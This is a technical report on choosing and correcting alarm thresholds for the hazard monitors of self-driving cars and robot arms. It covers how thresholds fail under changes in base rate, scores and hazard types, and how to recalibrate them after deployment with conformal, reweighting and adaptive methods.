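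Verification is probably the larger burden. Two levels have two possible transitions, three have six and four have twelve, and each may happen on a bend, in heavy traffic or with a worn-out brake. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify the threshold, the response, the deadline for that response and who is responsible for resolving the event for every condition a robot monitors. A level without clear specifications of this kind adds complexity but little protection. The simpler alternative is a single threshold, as in the parking car that Liao and colleagues simulated.

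The mild response can also become very frequent. If the car slows down in 5.5% of normal minutes, and minutes are independent, 97% of normal one-hour drives would include at least one slowdown. Passengers might accept that if the car slows gently. If slowing cost 0.3 instead of 0.1, because it causes delays and irritates drivers behind, the total cost at the same thresholds would be 336, which would remove nearly all of the advantage over a single threshold. Raising the slowing threshold to 1.94 and lowering the stopping threshold to 2.69 would reduce the cost to 295.

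*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also suggests that frequent activation of a safety filter can be a sign of shrinking safety margins, even when nothing has gone wrong yet. To use this sign, a team has to know how often the mild response occurs when the system is working normally. In the running example, about 549 slowdowns a week are normal, so 800 would justify an investigation.

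## Why does a threshold tuned on one dataset fail on another?

Every method described so far sets the threshold on recorded data and assumes that later driving resembles the recordings. The methods depend on different kinds of resemblance, so a change that makes one threshold fail may not affect another. Four changes matter most: hazards become rarer or more common, the monitor gives normal segments higher or lower scores, new kinds of hazard appear, and the monitor's alarms change the situations the car gets into.

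| What changes | Threshold from costs | Cap on false alarms | Bound on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | wrong | holds | holds |
| Scores of normal segments | wrong | fails | holds |
| Kinds of hazard | may still be good, but its expected cost is wrong | holds | fails |
| Situations that follow an alarm | can be wrong | holds for the first alarm in a run | can fail |

The table treats each change separately, but a snowstorm would bring several at once.

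### Fewer hazards on the road than in the data

Suppose a team tunes the monitor in the running example on recordings in which 1% of segments are hazards, and treats one miss as equal to 1,000 false alarms. Under the cost rule, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is then 99/1,000, or about 0.1, whereas on the road it should be about 10. The monitor reaches a ratio of 0.1 at a score of 0.73, so the team sets the threshold there instead of at 2.27.

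On the road, where one segment in 10,000 is a hazard, the car brakes in 23% of normal segments instead of 1.2%. The expected cost per 10,000 segments is about 2,340, compared with 349 at the right threshold and 1,000 with no monitor. Using the monitor at this threshold is therefore worse than having no monitor, even though the monitor is good and the team applied the cost rule correctly.

Precision falls in the same way. At a threshold of 2.45, half of all alarms are real on the recordings with 1% hazards, but only about one in 100 would be real on the road.

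A change in the share of hazards doesn't alter a threshold set by a cap on the false-alarm rate, which depends only on normal segments, or by a bound on the miss rate, which depends only on hazards. A 0.1% cap on the false-alarm rate gives a threshold of 3.09 whether hazards make up 1% of the recordings or none of them.

In published driving data, errors are even more common than in this example. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitored a network that finds road users in laser scans. It used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, and counted a frame as an error if the network missed any road user in a strip 11 metres wide and 50 metres long in front of the car. Errors made up 13.5% of the monitor's training frames, 16.4% of its validation frames and 15.3% of its test frames. In the running example, changing the base rate from 13.5% to 16.4% would move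 the best threshold by less than 0.1, while changing it from 15.3% to one in 10,000 would move the threshold by 2.5.

### Small shifts in normal scores

A slightly dirty lens might raise every normal score by half a standard deviation. At a threshold of 3.09, the false-alarm rate then rises from 0.1% to 0.48%, so the car makes 48 needless stops a week instead of ten. The same shift does proportionally less damage to looser caps:

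| Cap | Threshold | False-alarm rate after the shift | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 12.6% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.48% | 4.8 times |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.064% | 6.4 times |

A small shift in scores can multiply the false-alarm rate because a bell curve falls faster, relative to its height, further into the tail. Shifting the curve to the right by δ multiplies its height at a score t by e^(tδ − δ²/2), which grows exponentially with t. For a shift of 0.5 and a threshold of 3.09, this factor is 4.1. The false-alarm rate grows by a slightly larger factor, 4.8, because the shifted curve also falls less steeply above the threshold. Scores with heavier tails than a bell curve are less sensitive to a shift, but few teams have enough data to know the shape of the tail of their scores.

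A wider spread of scores raises the false-alarm rate, just as higher scores do. If the standard deviation of the normal scores grows by a fifth and their average stays the same, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 3.09 rises to 0.5%. A team that checked only the average score would miss this change.

Both the conformal threshold and the umbrella algorithm fail here, and more recordings don't help because they only describe the old scores more precisely. The distance term that extends a conformal guarantee to changed data, introduced earlier for miss rates, is about 0.20 for a shift of half a standard deviation. The guarantee would then limit the false-alarm rate only to at most 20%, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

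A downward shift is harder to notice. Suppose a new camera lowers all scores by 0.5, including those of hazards. At the threshold of 3.09, false alarms fall from 0.1% to 0.017% of normal minutes, and misses rise from 54% to 72%. The team sees fewer needless stops and may mistake this for an improvement.

Ward and colleagues, whose monitor watches a two-armed robot, say such shifts can come from changes in the surroundings or in how the operator works, and from worn hardware or drifting sensors. They warn that even a harmless change, such as a different background colour, might set off false alarms. In one of their simulations, a controller had to push a blue T-shaped block into place, and the monitor's scores were generally higher when the block was orange or green. Ward and colleagues counted those runs as failures because they had changed the colour to make the controller fail. But the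 score measures how unusual the scene is, so it may also rise when a new colour does no harm.

### Hazards unlike the recorded ones

If new kinds of hazard appear, the recordings no longer determine the miss rate. Suppose a team in the running example sets a threshold of 1.36, at which the monitor misses 5% of hazards of the recorded kinds, but a fifth of the hazards on the road are of a kind the team never recorded. Missed hazards of the known kinds then make up 4% of all hazards. The monitor may catch all of the new hazards or none, so the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. Recording more hazards of the known kinds doesn't narrow this range.

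The cap on false alarms is unaffected. The threshold from the cost rule may also remain a good choice, even though the estimate of its expected cost is wrong. Suppose all hazards on the road score 2 on average instead of 3. At the threshold of 2.27, the monitor misses 61% of them instead of 23%, and the expected cost rises from 349 to 722. A team that knew about the change would lower the threshold to 2.15, but that would reduce the cost only to 717. Almost all of the increase occurs because the score separates the new hazards poorly, and very little is due to the position of the threshold.

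Teams often can't say which kinds of hazard are missing from their recordings. Cheng and colleagues point out that the conditions in which a complex autonomous system should work are often defined only implicitly, by whatever data the developers collected. Those developers have no list of conditions to check their recordings against.

Unknown objects on the road, such as lost cargo, are an especially difficult case. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of methods that mark such objects pixel by pixel, notes that developers often have too few labelled examples to choose a good threshold, and that even a small error in the threshold can change these methods' performance a lot.

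### Alarms that change what happens next

Teams usually calibrate on recordings made with the alarm switched off, which don't show what happens after an alarm. Suppose a false alarm stops the car in an unusual position, with other cars passing close by, and this raises the monitor's score by 2 in the next minute. With a threshold of 2.27, the chance of another false alarm in that minute is 39%. False alarms therefore occur in short runs, and the share of normal minutes with a false alarm rises from 1.2% to 1.9%.

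A threshold tuned on runs recorded with the alarm off can fail when the alarm is on, because responding to an alarm can change the rest of the run. A cap on the share of runs with any false alarm still holds, since turning the alarm on changes nothing until it first sounds. A cap on the share of minutes with a false alarm may no longer hold, because it also counts the minutes after the first alarm.

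Over a longer period, alarms also change which hazards remain. Suppose engineers study the hazards that the monitor catches at a threshold of 2.27 and eliminate half of them by improving the car. The monitor still misses as many hazards as before, but its miss rate rises from 23% to 38% because there are fewer hazards in total. A bound on the miss rate would no longer hold, even though the car is safer. The drone controller described earlier had a similar effect on the remaining collisions by steering away from every state its monitor had flagged.

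Park and colleagues used their monitor to steer a simulated robot arm. At each step the robot's control network proposed several movements, and the arm carried out the one with the lowest failure score. The success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%, which means about a quarter fewer failures. The remaining failures happened even though the arm always made the lowest-scoring movement, so they may be harder to detect with the same monitor. Steering this way also tends to lower the scores of successful runs, so a threshold calibrated on unsteered runs would no longer match them. Park and colleagues report only the success rate for this experiment, so the size of either effect is unknown.

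### Tuning with and without the expected threat

The 2024 experiment by Dang and colleagues is the most systematic test of how tuning data affect a threshold. They combined three datasets of small images, two neural networks that classify them and four monitoring methods to make 24 monitors. Two of the methods used the network's internal activity and two used its outputs. Each monitor was meant to reject images the network had misclassified and accept the rest.

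Dang and colleagues then exposed each monitor to nine threats. Three were sets of images from classes that the network had never learned. Three were ordinary images that they had brightened, blurred or made coarser. The last three were adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Each test used ordinary images and one threat, and Dang and colleagues set the threshold on one of four kinds of tuning data:

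| Tuning data | Situation it represents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | the team has no examples of any threat |
| Ordinary images and the threat in the test | the team has identified the right threat |
| Ordinary images and the eight other threats | the team has prepared for threats, but not for this one |
| Ordinary images and all nine threats | the right threat is one of many |

Dang and colleagues set one threshold for each combination of 24 monitors, nine threats and four kinds of tuning data, 864 in all. The tuning and test images never overlapped. As described earlier, 116 of the thresholds tuned with plain F1 rejected every test image, so the researchers repeated the experiment with F1 on rebalanced data and with the g-mean.

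Tuning the threshold only on the threat used in the test gave the best results. Adding the eight other threats to the tuning data made the threshold worse. With those eight present, including the tested threat made no significant difference, because its images were too small a share of the total to influence the threshold.

Adding the eight other threats to the ordinary images helped when Dang and colleagues tuned the threshold using F1 on rebalanced data, but hurt when they used the g-mean. They then compared the better g-mean version, which used ordinary images alone, with the better F1 version, which included the other threats. The g-mean version did better when they judged the results by g-mean, and the two did not differ significantly when they judged them by F1. They conclude that a team that doesn't know which threat to expect should tune on ordinary images alone and use the g-mean.

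This conclusion partly reflects the choice of metric, since a threshold tuned for the g-mean has an advantage when it is also evaluated by the g-mean. The g-mean also implies a particular trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms, which may not suit the system. The finding that tuning on a pool of other threats can't replace tuning on the right one is more robust, because it held with both tuning measures.

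Dang and colleagues also compared setting the threshold by g-mean with the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct outputs. The g-mean threshold scored higher on both F1 and g-mean, but the 95% rule rejected fewer correct outputs, as it is designed to.

### Why a mixture of threats misleads

Different threats affect a monitor's scores differently. A strongly brightened photograph may get a high score because it looks unlike anything in the training data, even though the network classifies it correctly. An adversarial attack may make the network's output wrong while changing the image so little that the monitor gives it a low score. Mixing many threats therefore spreads out the scores of both correct and wrong outputs, so the two groups overlap more than they would with any single threat.

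Dang and colleagues show this failure with one monitor and one adversarial attack. On the mixed data, the threshold chosen by F1 was too low, because it was lowered to catch the wrong outputs with unusually low scores. The threshold chosen by g-mean was too high, because it was raised to accept the correct outputs with unusually high scores.

The running example shows how large these errors can be. With the example's usual scores, the g-mean gives a threshold of 1.5, at which the monitor misses 6.7% of hazards. Suppose instead that half of the normal segments in the tuning data come from strange but harmless scenes, which have an average score of 2. The threshold then rises to about 2.0. If such scenes are rare on the road, the monitor misses 17% of hazards there.

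Tuning for F1 errs in the other direction. On data with equal numbers of hazards and normal segments, the threshold that maximizes F1 is about 1.46. If half of those hazards are of a kind that scores only 1 on average, that threshold falls to 0.69. Using the lower threshold on the road raises the false-alarm rate from 7% to 25%, even if the low-scoring kind never occurs there.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about vehicles. The images are tiny, each test uses single images, and the networks misclassified between 7% and 27% of ordinary ones, so errors were never rare. Nothing responded to the alarms, whereas a car that brakes ends up in a different situation. Each statistical test compares the methods' rankings across 216 cases, which shows that one kind of tuning data was usually better than another but not by how much. Each threat also changes the share of errors, the scores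 of correct outputs and the kinds of error at once, so the experiment does not separate these causes of failure.

### One threshold in fog, at night and after retraining

Few studies measure what happens to a fixed threshold when conditions change, partly because benchmarks usually use metrics that don't require a threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) measures this for YOLOv8x, a public object detector. The threshold applies to the detector's own confidence instead of a separate monitor's score. The detector reports an object only when its confidence reaches the threshold, so it misses objects if the threshold is too high and reports objects that aren't there if it is too low.

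Taylor and colleagues allowed an object detector to miss up to 20% of the objects in an image on average. They first calibrated a single threshold on about 1,000 traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. In fog, the detector missed 25.1% of objects, and it exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed about 19% in all four, but it reported 1.6 to 6.2 false objects per image.

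The change from day to night was worse. On BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, a threshold calibrated on clear days made the detector miss 28–36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold until it missed only 20% produced 43–117 false detections per image, too many for a car to act on. The main problem at night is probably the detector's confidence scores, which seem to separate real objects from background too poorly for any threshold to work well.

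A change of country can have a similar effect. In a 2023 study cited by Taylor and colleagues, Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector and set its thresholds on images from one driving dataset, then tested it on another. The detector missed 58% of objects, while only 13% of the objects it reported were false. Taylor and colleagues don't give the miss rate on the original dataset, so the change of dataset may not explain all of those misses. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) describes methods trained on German streets that marked many false obstacles on Indian roads, and even more at night, but it supports this with example images rather than error rates.

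A threshold can still give roughly the intended false-alarm rate after mild changes to the data. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a monitor that looks for adversarial attacks on an image classifier. Its threshold was set to give 5% false alarms on 5,000 clean images, and it gave 5.58% on another 5,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate stayed close to 5% when the images were slightly brighter or had slightly different contrast, but rose well above that under heavy pixelation or noise. Setting a new threshold for each kind of altered image brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, which confirms that the alterations had caused the extra false alarms. It doesn't show how many attacks the monitor would still catch, because a new threshold restores the false-alarm rate even if the monitor's score can't distinguish attacks from clean images.

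Scores can also shift when the software changes but the road stays the same. Two fire detectors mentioned earlier missed 17% and 8% of images at the same confidence threshold. Yatbaz and colleagues found large differences even between copies of one monitor. They trained it three times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training, and set the threshold at 0.5 each time. The copies ranked frames about equally well, with almost identical AUROCs of about 0.68, but their scores were on different scales. Their false-alarm rates averaged 46% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so the highest and lowest rates were at least 26 points apart.

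Yatbaz and colleagues improved a monitor by letting it use several frames in a row, which raised its AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. With the threshold kept at 0.5, false alarms fell from 47% to 37%, but the share of errors caught also fell, from 74% to 66%. A team that installed the better monitor without changing the threshold would have unintentionally accepted more missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms.

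### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

Park and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion for robot arms. They set a threshold using successful runs of familiar tasks, then applied it to tasks the monitor had not seen in training. They suggest that such thresholds "transfer well in practice", but acknowledge that the formal guarantee holds only approximately for unseen tasks.

The table gives the balanced accuracy for each control network they monitored, averaged over false-alarm caps of 15%, 20% and 25%.

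| Control network and tasks | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| π0, the same simulated tasks | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, a second set of simulated tasks | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, real arm with kitchen objects | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Four of the five rows support the claim, and the third shows a clear drop. Balanced accuracy doesn't separate false alarms from misses, so we can't use it to determine which caused the drop. For π0, which succeeded in 84% of its runs, we can estimate the false-alarm rate by combining balanced accuracy with the overall share of runs the monitor judged correctly. If π0's success rate was about the same on new tasks, the false-alarm rate was roughly 6% on familiar tasks and 7% on new ones, which is good evidence of transfer for this network. This calculation doesn't work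 for the other simulated networks because their successes and failures were too evenly split.

Calibration also seems to have helped. When Park and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5, balanced accuracy on new tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.79 for OpenVLA and from 0.83 to 0.71 for π0.

However, the new tasks were not very different from the familiar ones. In the simulations, Park and colleagues held out three of ten tasks from the same collection. On the real arm, they held out one task of four, so they might calibrate the monitor on placing a yellow cube in a container and test it on placing a green one. The arm and the control network stayed the same, and the real robot's control network had been trained on every task, including those that were new to the monitor. The tests varied the objects and instructions, but included no change comparable to switching from day to night or from one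 camera to another.

A threshold doesn't always transfer well, even between simulated tasks. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested on new tasks, the false-alarm rate nearly doubled.

The caps in these robot studies are also too loose to show how a strict threshold would perform. In the running example, a shift of half a standard deviation raises the false-alarm rate from 20% to 37%. If detections stayed the same, balanced accuracy would fall by eight points, which a test might reveal. Under a 0.1% cap, the same shift makes false alarms almost five times as frequent but lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.2 points, far less than the variation between Park and colleagues' repeated experiments.

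Measuring transfer under a strict cap takes much longer recordings. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the validation part of nuScenes contains only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour. With a 0.1% cap in the running example, 50 normal minutes would contain an average of 0.05 false alarms before the shift and 0.24 after it, so most tests of that length would contain none under either condition. A week of normal driving under each condition would contain about 10 false alarms before the shift and 48 after it, enough to tell the two rates apart if the minutes are independent.

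## How can a threshold be corrected after deployment?

After deployment, a team can observe false alarms much more easily than misses. Each alarm slows or stops the car, so someone can watch the video the same day and judge whether there was a hazard. A missed hazard triggers no alarm, so it looks like normal driving in the records unless it leads to a crash, a near miss or an intervention by the driver.

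In the running example, a threshold of 3.09 causes about ten false alarms a week and misses a hazard about every two weeks. A reviewer watching randomly chosen quiet minutes would need to watch about 310 hours of video, on average, to find one missed hazard. Operators can therefore use field data to correct the false-alarm rate, but the data give very little guidance on misses.

### Noticing that an error rate has risen

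Before correcting a threshold, the team has to know that something has changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a test that follows a deployed model's error rate continuously:

1. Label a sample recorded before deployment and compute an upper confidence limit U on the old error rate.
2. As labelled cases arrive from operation, keep updating a lower confidence limit L on the average error rate so far.
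3. Signal a problem when L exceeds U by more than a chosen tolerance, which can be a fixed amount or a percentage of U.

An ordinary confidence limit is valid for one look at the data, so a team that recomputed it after every batch would get far too many false signals. Podkopaev and Ramdas use limits that hold simultaneously at all times, based on the accumulated-evidence methods described earlier. If the error rate stays within the tolerance, the probability of ever signalling is at most δ, which the team chooses.

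The tolerance lets the team ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits within the image consistently did enough harm to exceed the tolerance, although people would probably find it the mildest. A 0.1% cap on false alarms needs a relative tolerance instead, because even a tenfold rise, from 0.1% to 1%, is less than one percentage point.

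The dirty lens in the previous section raised every normal score by 0.5, which increased the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.48%. With δ at 1%, a test designed for this change would detect it after about 21 hours and six false alarms. If the miss rate instead rose from 54% to 72%, the equivalent test would require about 63 hazards. A single car would take more than a year to encounter that many, and the team would have to identify all of them, including those the monitor missed.

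A test that averages over the whole period since deployment reacts slowly to a problem that begins after a year of good performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every step and responding to the first signal from any of them. The average time between false signals is then at least 1/δ steps. To limit false signals to an average of one a year, δ has to be about 1 in 500,000, and the test designed for the dirty lens then takes about two and a half days instead of 21 hours.

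Later work tries to reduce the need for labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks how often new data exceed a threshold chosen to indicate likely errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a few true labels with predicted ones. Neither approach solves the problem of missed hazards, because a hazard that looks normal to the monitor may also look normal to the model that predicts errors.

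### Recalibrating after the lens gets dirty

Cleaning the lens is the best correction. If that isn't possible, raising the threshold from 3.09 to 3.59 restores the 0.1% cap. A team that doesn't know the size of the shift can find the new threshold from fresh normal recordings. As with the original calibration, this takes at least 17 hours of driving for the conformal threshold and 50 hours for the umbrella algorithm.

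People need to review only the few minutes that raise alarms, because only the highest scores affect the threshold and almost every quiet minute is normal. The old threshold would produce about 14 false alarms in 50 hours and 48 in a full week.

Raising the threshold also increases misses. How many hazards the monitor then misses depends on whether the dirty lens changed their scores too:

| | Threshold | False alarms in 10,000 segments | Miss rate if hazard scores stay the same | Miss rate if hazard scores also rise by 0.5 |
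|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 3.09 | 10 | 54% | 54% |
| Dirty lens, old threshold | 3.09 | 48 | 54% | 34% |
| Dirty lens, new threshold | 3.59 | 10 | 72% | 54% |

The correction adds almost 20 percentage points to the miss rate in either case, and the team can't tell from the false alarms which column applies. These figures also assume that the team finds the threshold exactly. If hazard scores stay the same, the umbrella algorithm's safety margin raises the average miss rate to about 79% with a week of recordings and 84% with 50 hours.

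Restoring the cap may not be the right decision. If hazard scores stay the same and a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the higher threshold raises the expected loss per 10,000 segments from 584 to 732. At a ratio of 85, which the original cap implied, the loss falls from 94 to 71. A team that recalibrates automatically restores the cap without comparing these losses.

### Rescaling the odds for a new base rate

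If only the share of hazards has changed, the team can correct the monitor's probabilities without new calibration recordings, just as it can for hazards staged on a test track. With b for the base rate in the old data and b′ for the base rate in operation,

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)].

The team in the previous section tuned its monitor on recordings with 1% hazards and set the threshold at 0.73. To correct for the true base rate on the road, the formula divides the odds of a hazard by 101, which raises the threshold by 1.54, from 0.73 to 2.27. This is the right value if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

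The new base rate, b′, is hard to find. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a way to estimate it from unlabelled data. The method starts with the old base rate, calculates the hazard probability of every new segment, and takes the average as the new estimate of the base rate. It then rescales the probabilities to match this estimate and averages them again, repeating until the estimate settles.

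This works only if hazards and normal segments each still produce the same scores as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas doubt that such assumptions are realistic. In their medical example, an epidemic makes a disease more common while mutations change its symptoms. Snow could similarly make hazards more frequent for a car and change how they look.

With the dirty lens, the method would attribute the higher scores to more hazards and estimate a base rate of almost 4%, nearly 400 times the true value. The cost rule would then lower the threshold from 2.27 to about 0.28, and the car would brake in 59% of normal minutes.

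Even if the scores haven't changed, rare hazards are hard to count this way. In the running example, an estimate with a standard error of 30% takes about 1.25 million unlabelled minutes, or more than two years. Counting 11 actual hazards gives the same precision in 11 weeks, provided the team finds them all.

### Giving old recordings new weights

Alternatively, the mix of driving conditions may have changed while scores within each condition have not, as when a car calibrated mostly by day moves to a night service. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* illustrates this with two groups. If the calibration data come mainly from the group with lower scores, the ordinary threshold is much too low when the other group becomes more common.

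Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving more weight to recordings that resemble the new conditions. For a cap α on false alarms, the method works as follows:

1. Give each normal calibration segment a weight w, the density of its conditions in operation divided by their density in the calibration data.
2. Add the weight of the new segment, as if it had an infinitely high score.
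3. Divide all the weights by their total. The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights of all scores up to that point add up to at least 1 − α.

Equal weights give the ordinary conformal threshold. A classifier trained on unlabelled data to distinguish old inputs from new ones can provide the weights. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, that input's weight is proportional to p / (1 − p).

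Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aircraft wing noise, with prediction intervals meant to miss 10% of values. After they shifted the test data, unweighted intervals missed 17.8%. Weighting reduced this to 9.2% when the weights were known and 9.0% when a classifier estimated them. Results varied more from trial to trial than without a shift, because the weighted threshold relied on fewer recordings.

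The effective sample size, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), is a common estimate of how many recordings remain useful. The table applies it to 10,000 segments. The brightness rows assume that brightness follows a bell curve whose average shifts.

| Change in conditions | Effective segments |
|---|---|
| Night driving rises from 10% to 50% | 3,600 |
| Night driving rises from 1% to 50% | 400 |
| Brightness shifts by one standard deviation | 3,700 |
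| Brightness shifts by two standard deviations | 180 |
| Brightness shifts by three standard deviations | 1 |

In the second row, a new night segment makes up about 0.5% of the total weight, more than the 0.1% cap. The threshold at night is then infinite, so the monitor never raises an alarm. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the monitor misses every hazard at night.

When the cap on the error rate is strict, the usual effective sample size can be far too high. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the old data and about 1% of the new. Recordings from this subgroup get a weight of 21, yet the usual formula still counts 10,000 recordings as about 8,300. Pournaderi instead takes the most heavily weighted share of the new population, equal in size to the error cap, and divides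 the number of recordings by the average weight in that share. For a 5% cap, the average is 5.2, which leaves about 1,900 recordings. For a 0.1% cap, it is 21, which leaves about 480. This is the right number if the subgroup also has the highest scores, as unusual driving conditions might.

The weights should depend on a few measured conditions, such as light and rain, rather than on the whole image. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest this when a change in a simple variable explains the change in complicated data. The method can't correct for the dirty lens, because no old image has the same smear. A classifier could tell old images from new ones almost perfectly, so the resulting weights would be useless.

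### Moving the threshold after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the threshold continuously without assuming anything about how the data change. Their method doesn't use a fixed error rate α to set the threshold. It uses a working value α_t and updates it after every outcome:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t).

For a monitor with a cap on false alarms, err_t is 1 if a normal segment raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't. The threshold is set so that a fraction α_t of the calibration scores exceed it. A false alarm lowers α_t and so raises the threshold, while each normal segment without an alarm lowers the threshold slightly. The step size γ controls how quickly the threshold changes.

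After T segments, the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (T × γ),

where α_1 is the starting value. This holds for any sequence of scores. The proof relies on α_t staying between −γ and 1 + γ. Once α_t is below zero, the threshold is infinite and no further false alarm can lower it, and the reverse happens above 1. Since α_t can't move far overall, false alarms and quiet segments have to balance in the long run.

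Gibbs and Candès predicted how much share prices would fluctuate, using a step size of 0.005 and a target error rate of 10%. Their method kept the error rate near the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed calibration failed.

The same step size is too large for a 0.1% cap. A single false alarm would lower α_t from 0.1% to about −0.4%, and the monitor could not raise an alarm for the next 13 hours. In the running example, even with no shift, the monitor would be off more than 40% of the time. It would miss over 70% of hazards, compared with 54% for a fixed threshold, although its long-run false-alarm rate would still be exactly 0.1%.

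A step size of 0.0001 avoids these long interruptions. After the lens gets dirty, it would typically lower the false-alarm rate from 0.48% to below 0.2% in about three days. But it makes the formal guarantee very slow. For one car, the bound ensures a false-alarm rate of at most 0.2% only after 19 years. A hundred cars that share one threshold would reach that rate in ten weeks. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that the earlier theory suggests matching the step size to how much the best α_t varies over time, but a team rarely knows this in advance.

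A long-run average also allows clusters of errors. A car could brake needlessly ten times in ten minutes and still meet a 0.1% cap if it made almost no errors for the rest of the week. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) describes an option that fails every time during an outage but still has a high overall success rate because it worked well before. Cao and colleagues also object that adaptive conformal methods can't limit the chance of a false alarm at every moment of a run.

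The update can also hide a growing problem. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a system that answers multiple-choice questions by listing the options it can't rule out. After a harmful change in the questions, a fixed threshold left the right answer off the list 49% of the time. An adaptive threshold kept this error rate close to its 10% target, but only by listing almost nine of the ten options on average. The error rate alone would hardly have revealed the change. A monitor that adapts to false alarms can similarly hide an increase in missed hazards. With the dirty lens, the threshold would drift up towards 3.59 and the false-alarm rate would look normal again, but the miss rate could rise to 72%.

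*Streaming Failure Forecasting*, the 2026 study of robot monitors mentioned earlier, shows that a monitor's performance depends on which outcomes update its threshold. When the monitor updated only after successful runs, it flagged 94.1% of failures and 8.2% of successes. When it updated after every run, it flagged 29.4% of failures and 0.5% of successes. Failed runs have high scores, so including them probably pushed the threshold up. Even when it updated only after successes, the monitor flagged 19% to 37% of them once several changes happened together and failures became frequent. In the running example, real hazards cause only about one alarm in 23, so mistakenly counting them as false alarms would do much less damage.

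A sensible safeguard is to limit how far the threshold can rise before someone inspects the car. Once the threshold reaches that limit, further false alarms no longer change it, so reaching the limit should trigger an inspection.

### A threshold for each condition

If the car can measure conditions such as darkness or rain, it can use a separate threshold for each. Suppose a fifth of driving is at night, and normal scores are 0.5 higher then. A single threshold of 3.27 keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 0.1%, but the rate is 0.05% by day and 0.28% at night. Thresholds of 3.09 by day and 3.59 at night keep the rate at 0.1% in both.

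Each condition needs its own recordings. If rainy nights make up 2% of driving, one car takes five weeks to record enough normal rainy-night segments for a conformal threshold with a 0.1% cap, and 15 weeks for the umbrella algorithm. Two times of day, four kinds of weather and three kinds of road make 24 combinations, for which the umbrella algorithm needs at least 71,880 segments in total. A fleet could collect these, although the rarest combinations would take longest.

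Bounding the miss rate separately for each driving condition is much harder. If 2% of hazards happen on rainy nights, a single car would take about 56 years to encounter the 59 rainy-night hazards that the umbrella algorithm needs to bound the miss rate at 5%.

A team can avoid dividing its data by training a model to adjust for conditions and then calibrating one number for all of them. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the distance a robot keeps from obstacles. A small network computed the distance from features such as passage width, and calibration added the same offset everywhere. In simulations with missed and hidden obstacles, the robot reached its goal in 91.5% of trials, compared with 87.8% with a fixed distance, and its paths were shorter. The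 same approach could set alarm thresholds, but the single offset guarantees only the average error rate across conditions, not the rate in a particular condition such as rainy nights.

### Learning a threshold from human labels

The methods so far mostly correct false alarms. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, try to control misses during operation. The "false positives" in their title are unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts as normal, which are misses in this report's terms. They point out that the usual rule of accepting 95% of familiar inputs can also accept 60–96% of unfamiliar ones.

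Their system works as follows:

1. Start by raising an alarm on every input, and have a person label each one.
2. From the labels, estimate the miss rate at every possible threshold and add a safety margin that shrinks as labels accumulate.
3. Choose the threshold with the fewest alarms at which the estimate plus the margin is within the limit.
4. From then on, have people label every alarm and a random 20% of the other inputs. Count each miss found in the random sample five times, to represent the ones nobody checked.

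If the kind of unfamiliar input changes, the system can use only the most recent labelled examples, or start over with a threshold that raises an alarm on every input. Keeping fewer examples lets the system detect the change sooner, but it also widens the safety margin and so causes more alarms. The formal guarantee holds only when the distribution of the data doesn't change.

Vishwakarma and colleagues set the miss limit at 5% and measured how long the system took to find its first usable threshold in simulations:

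| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Inputs before the first usable threshold |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 3,549 |
| 5% | 7,054 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 |

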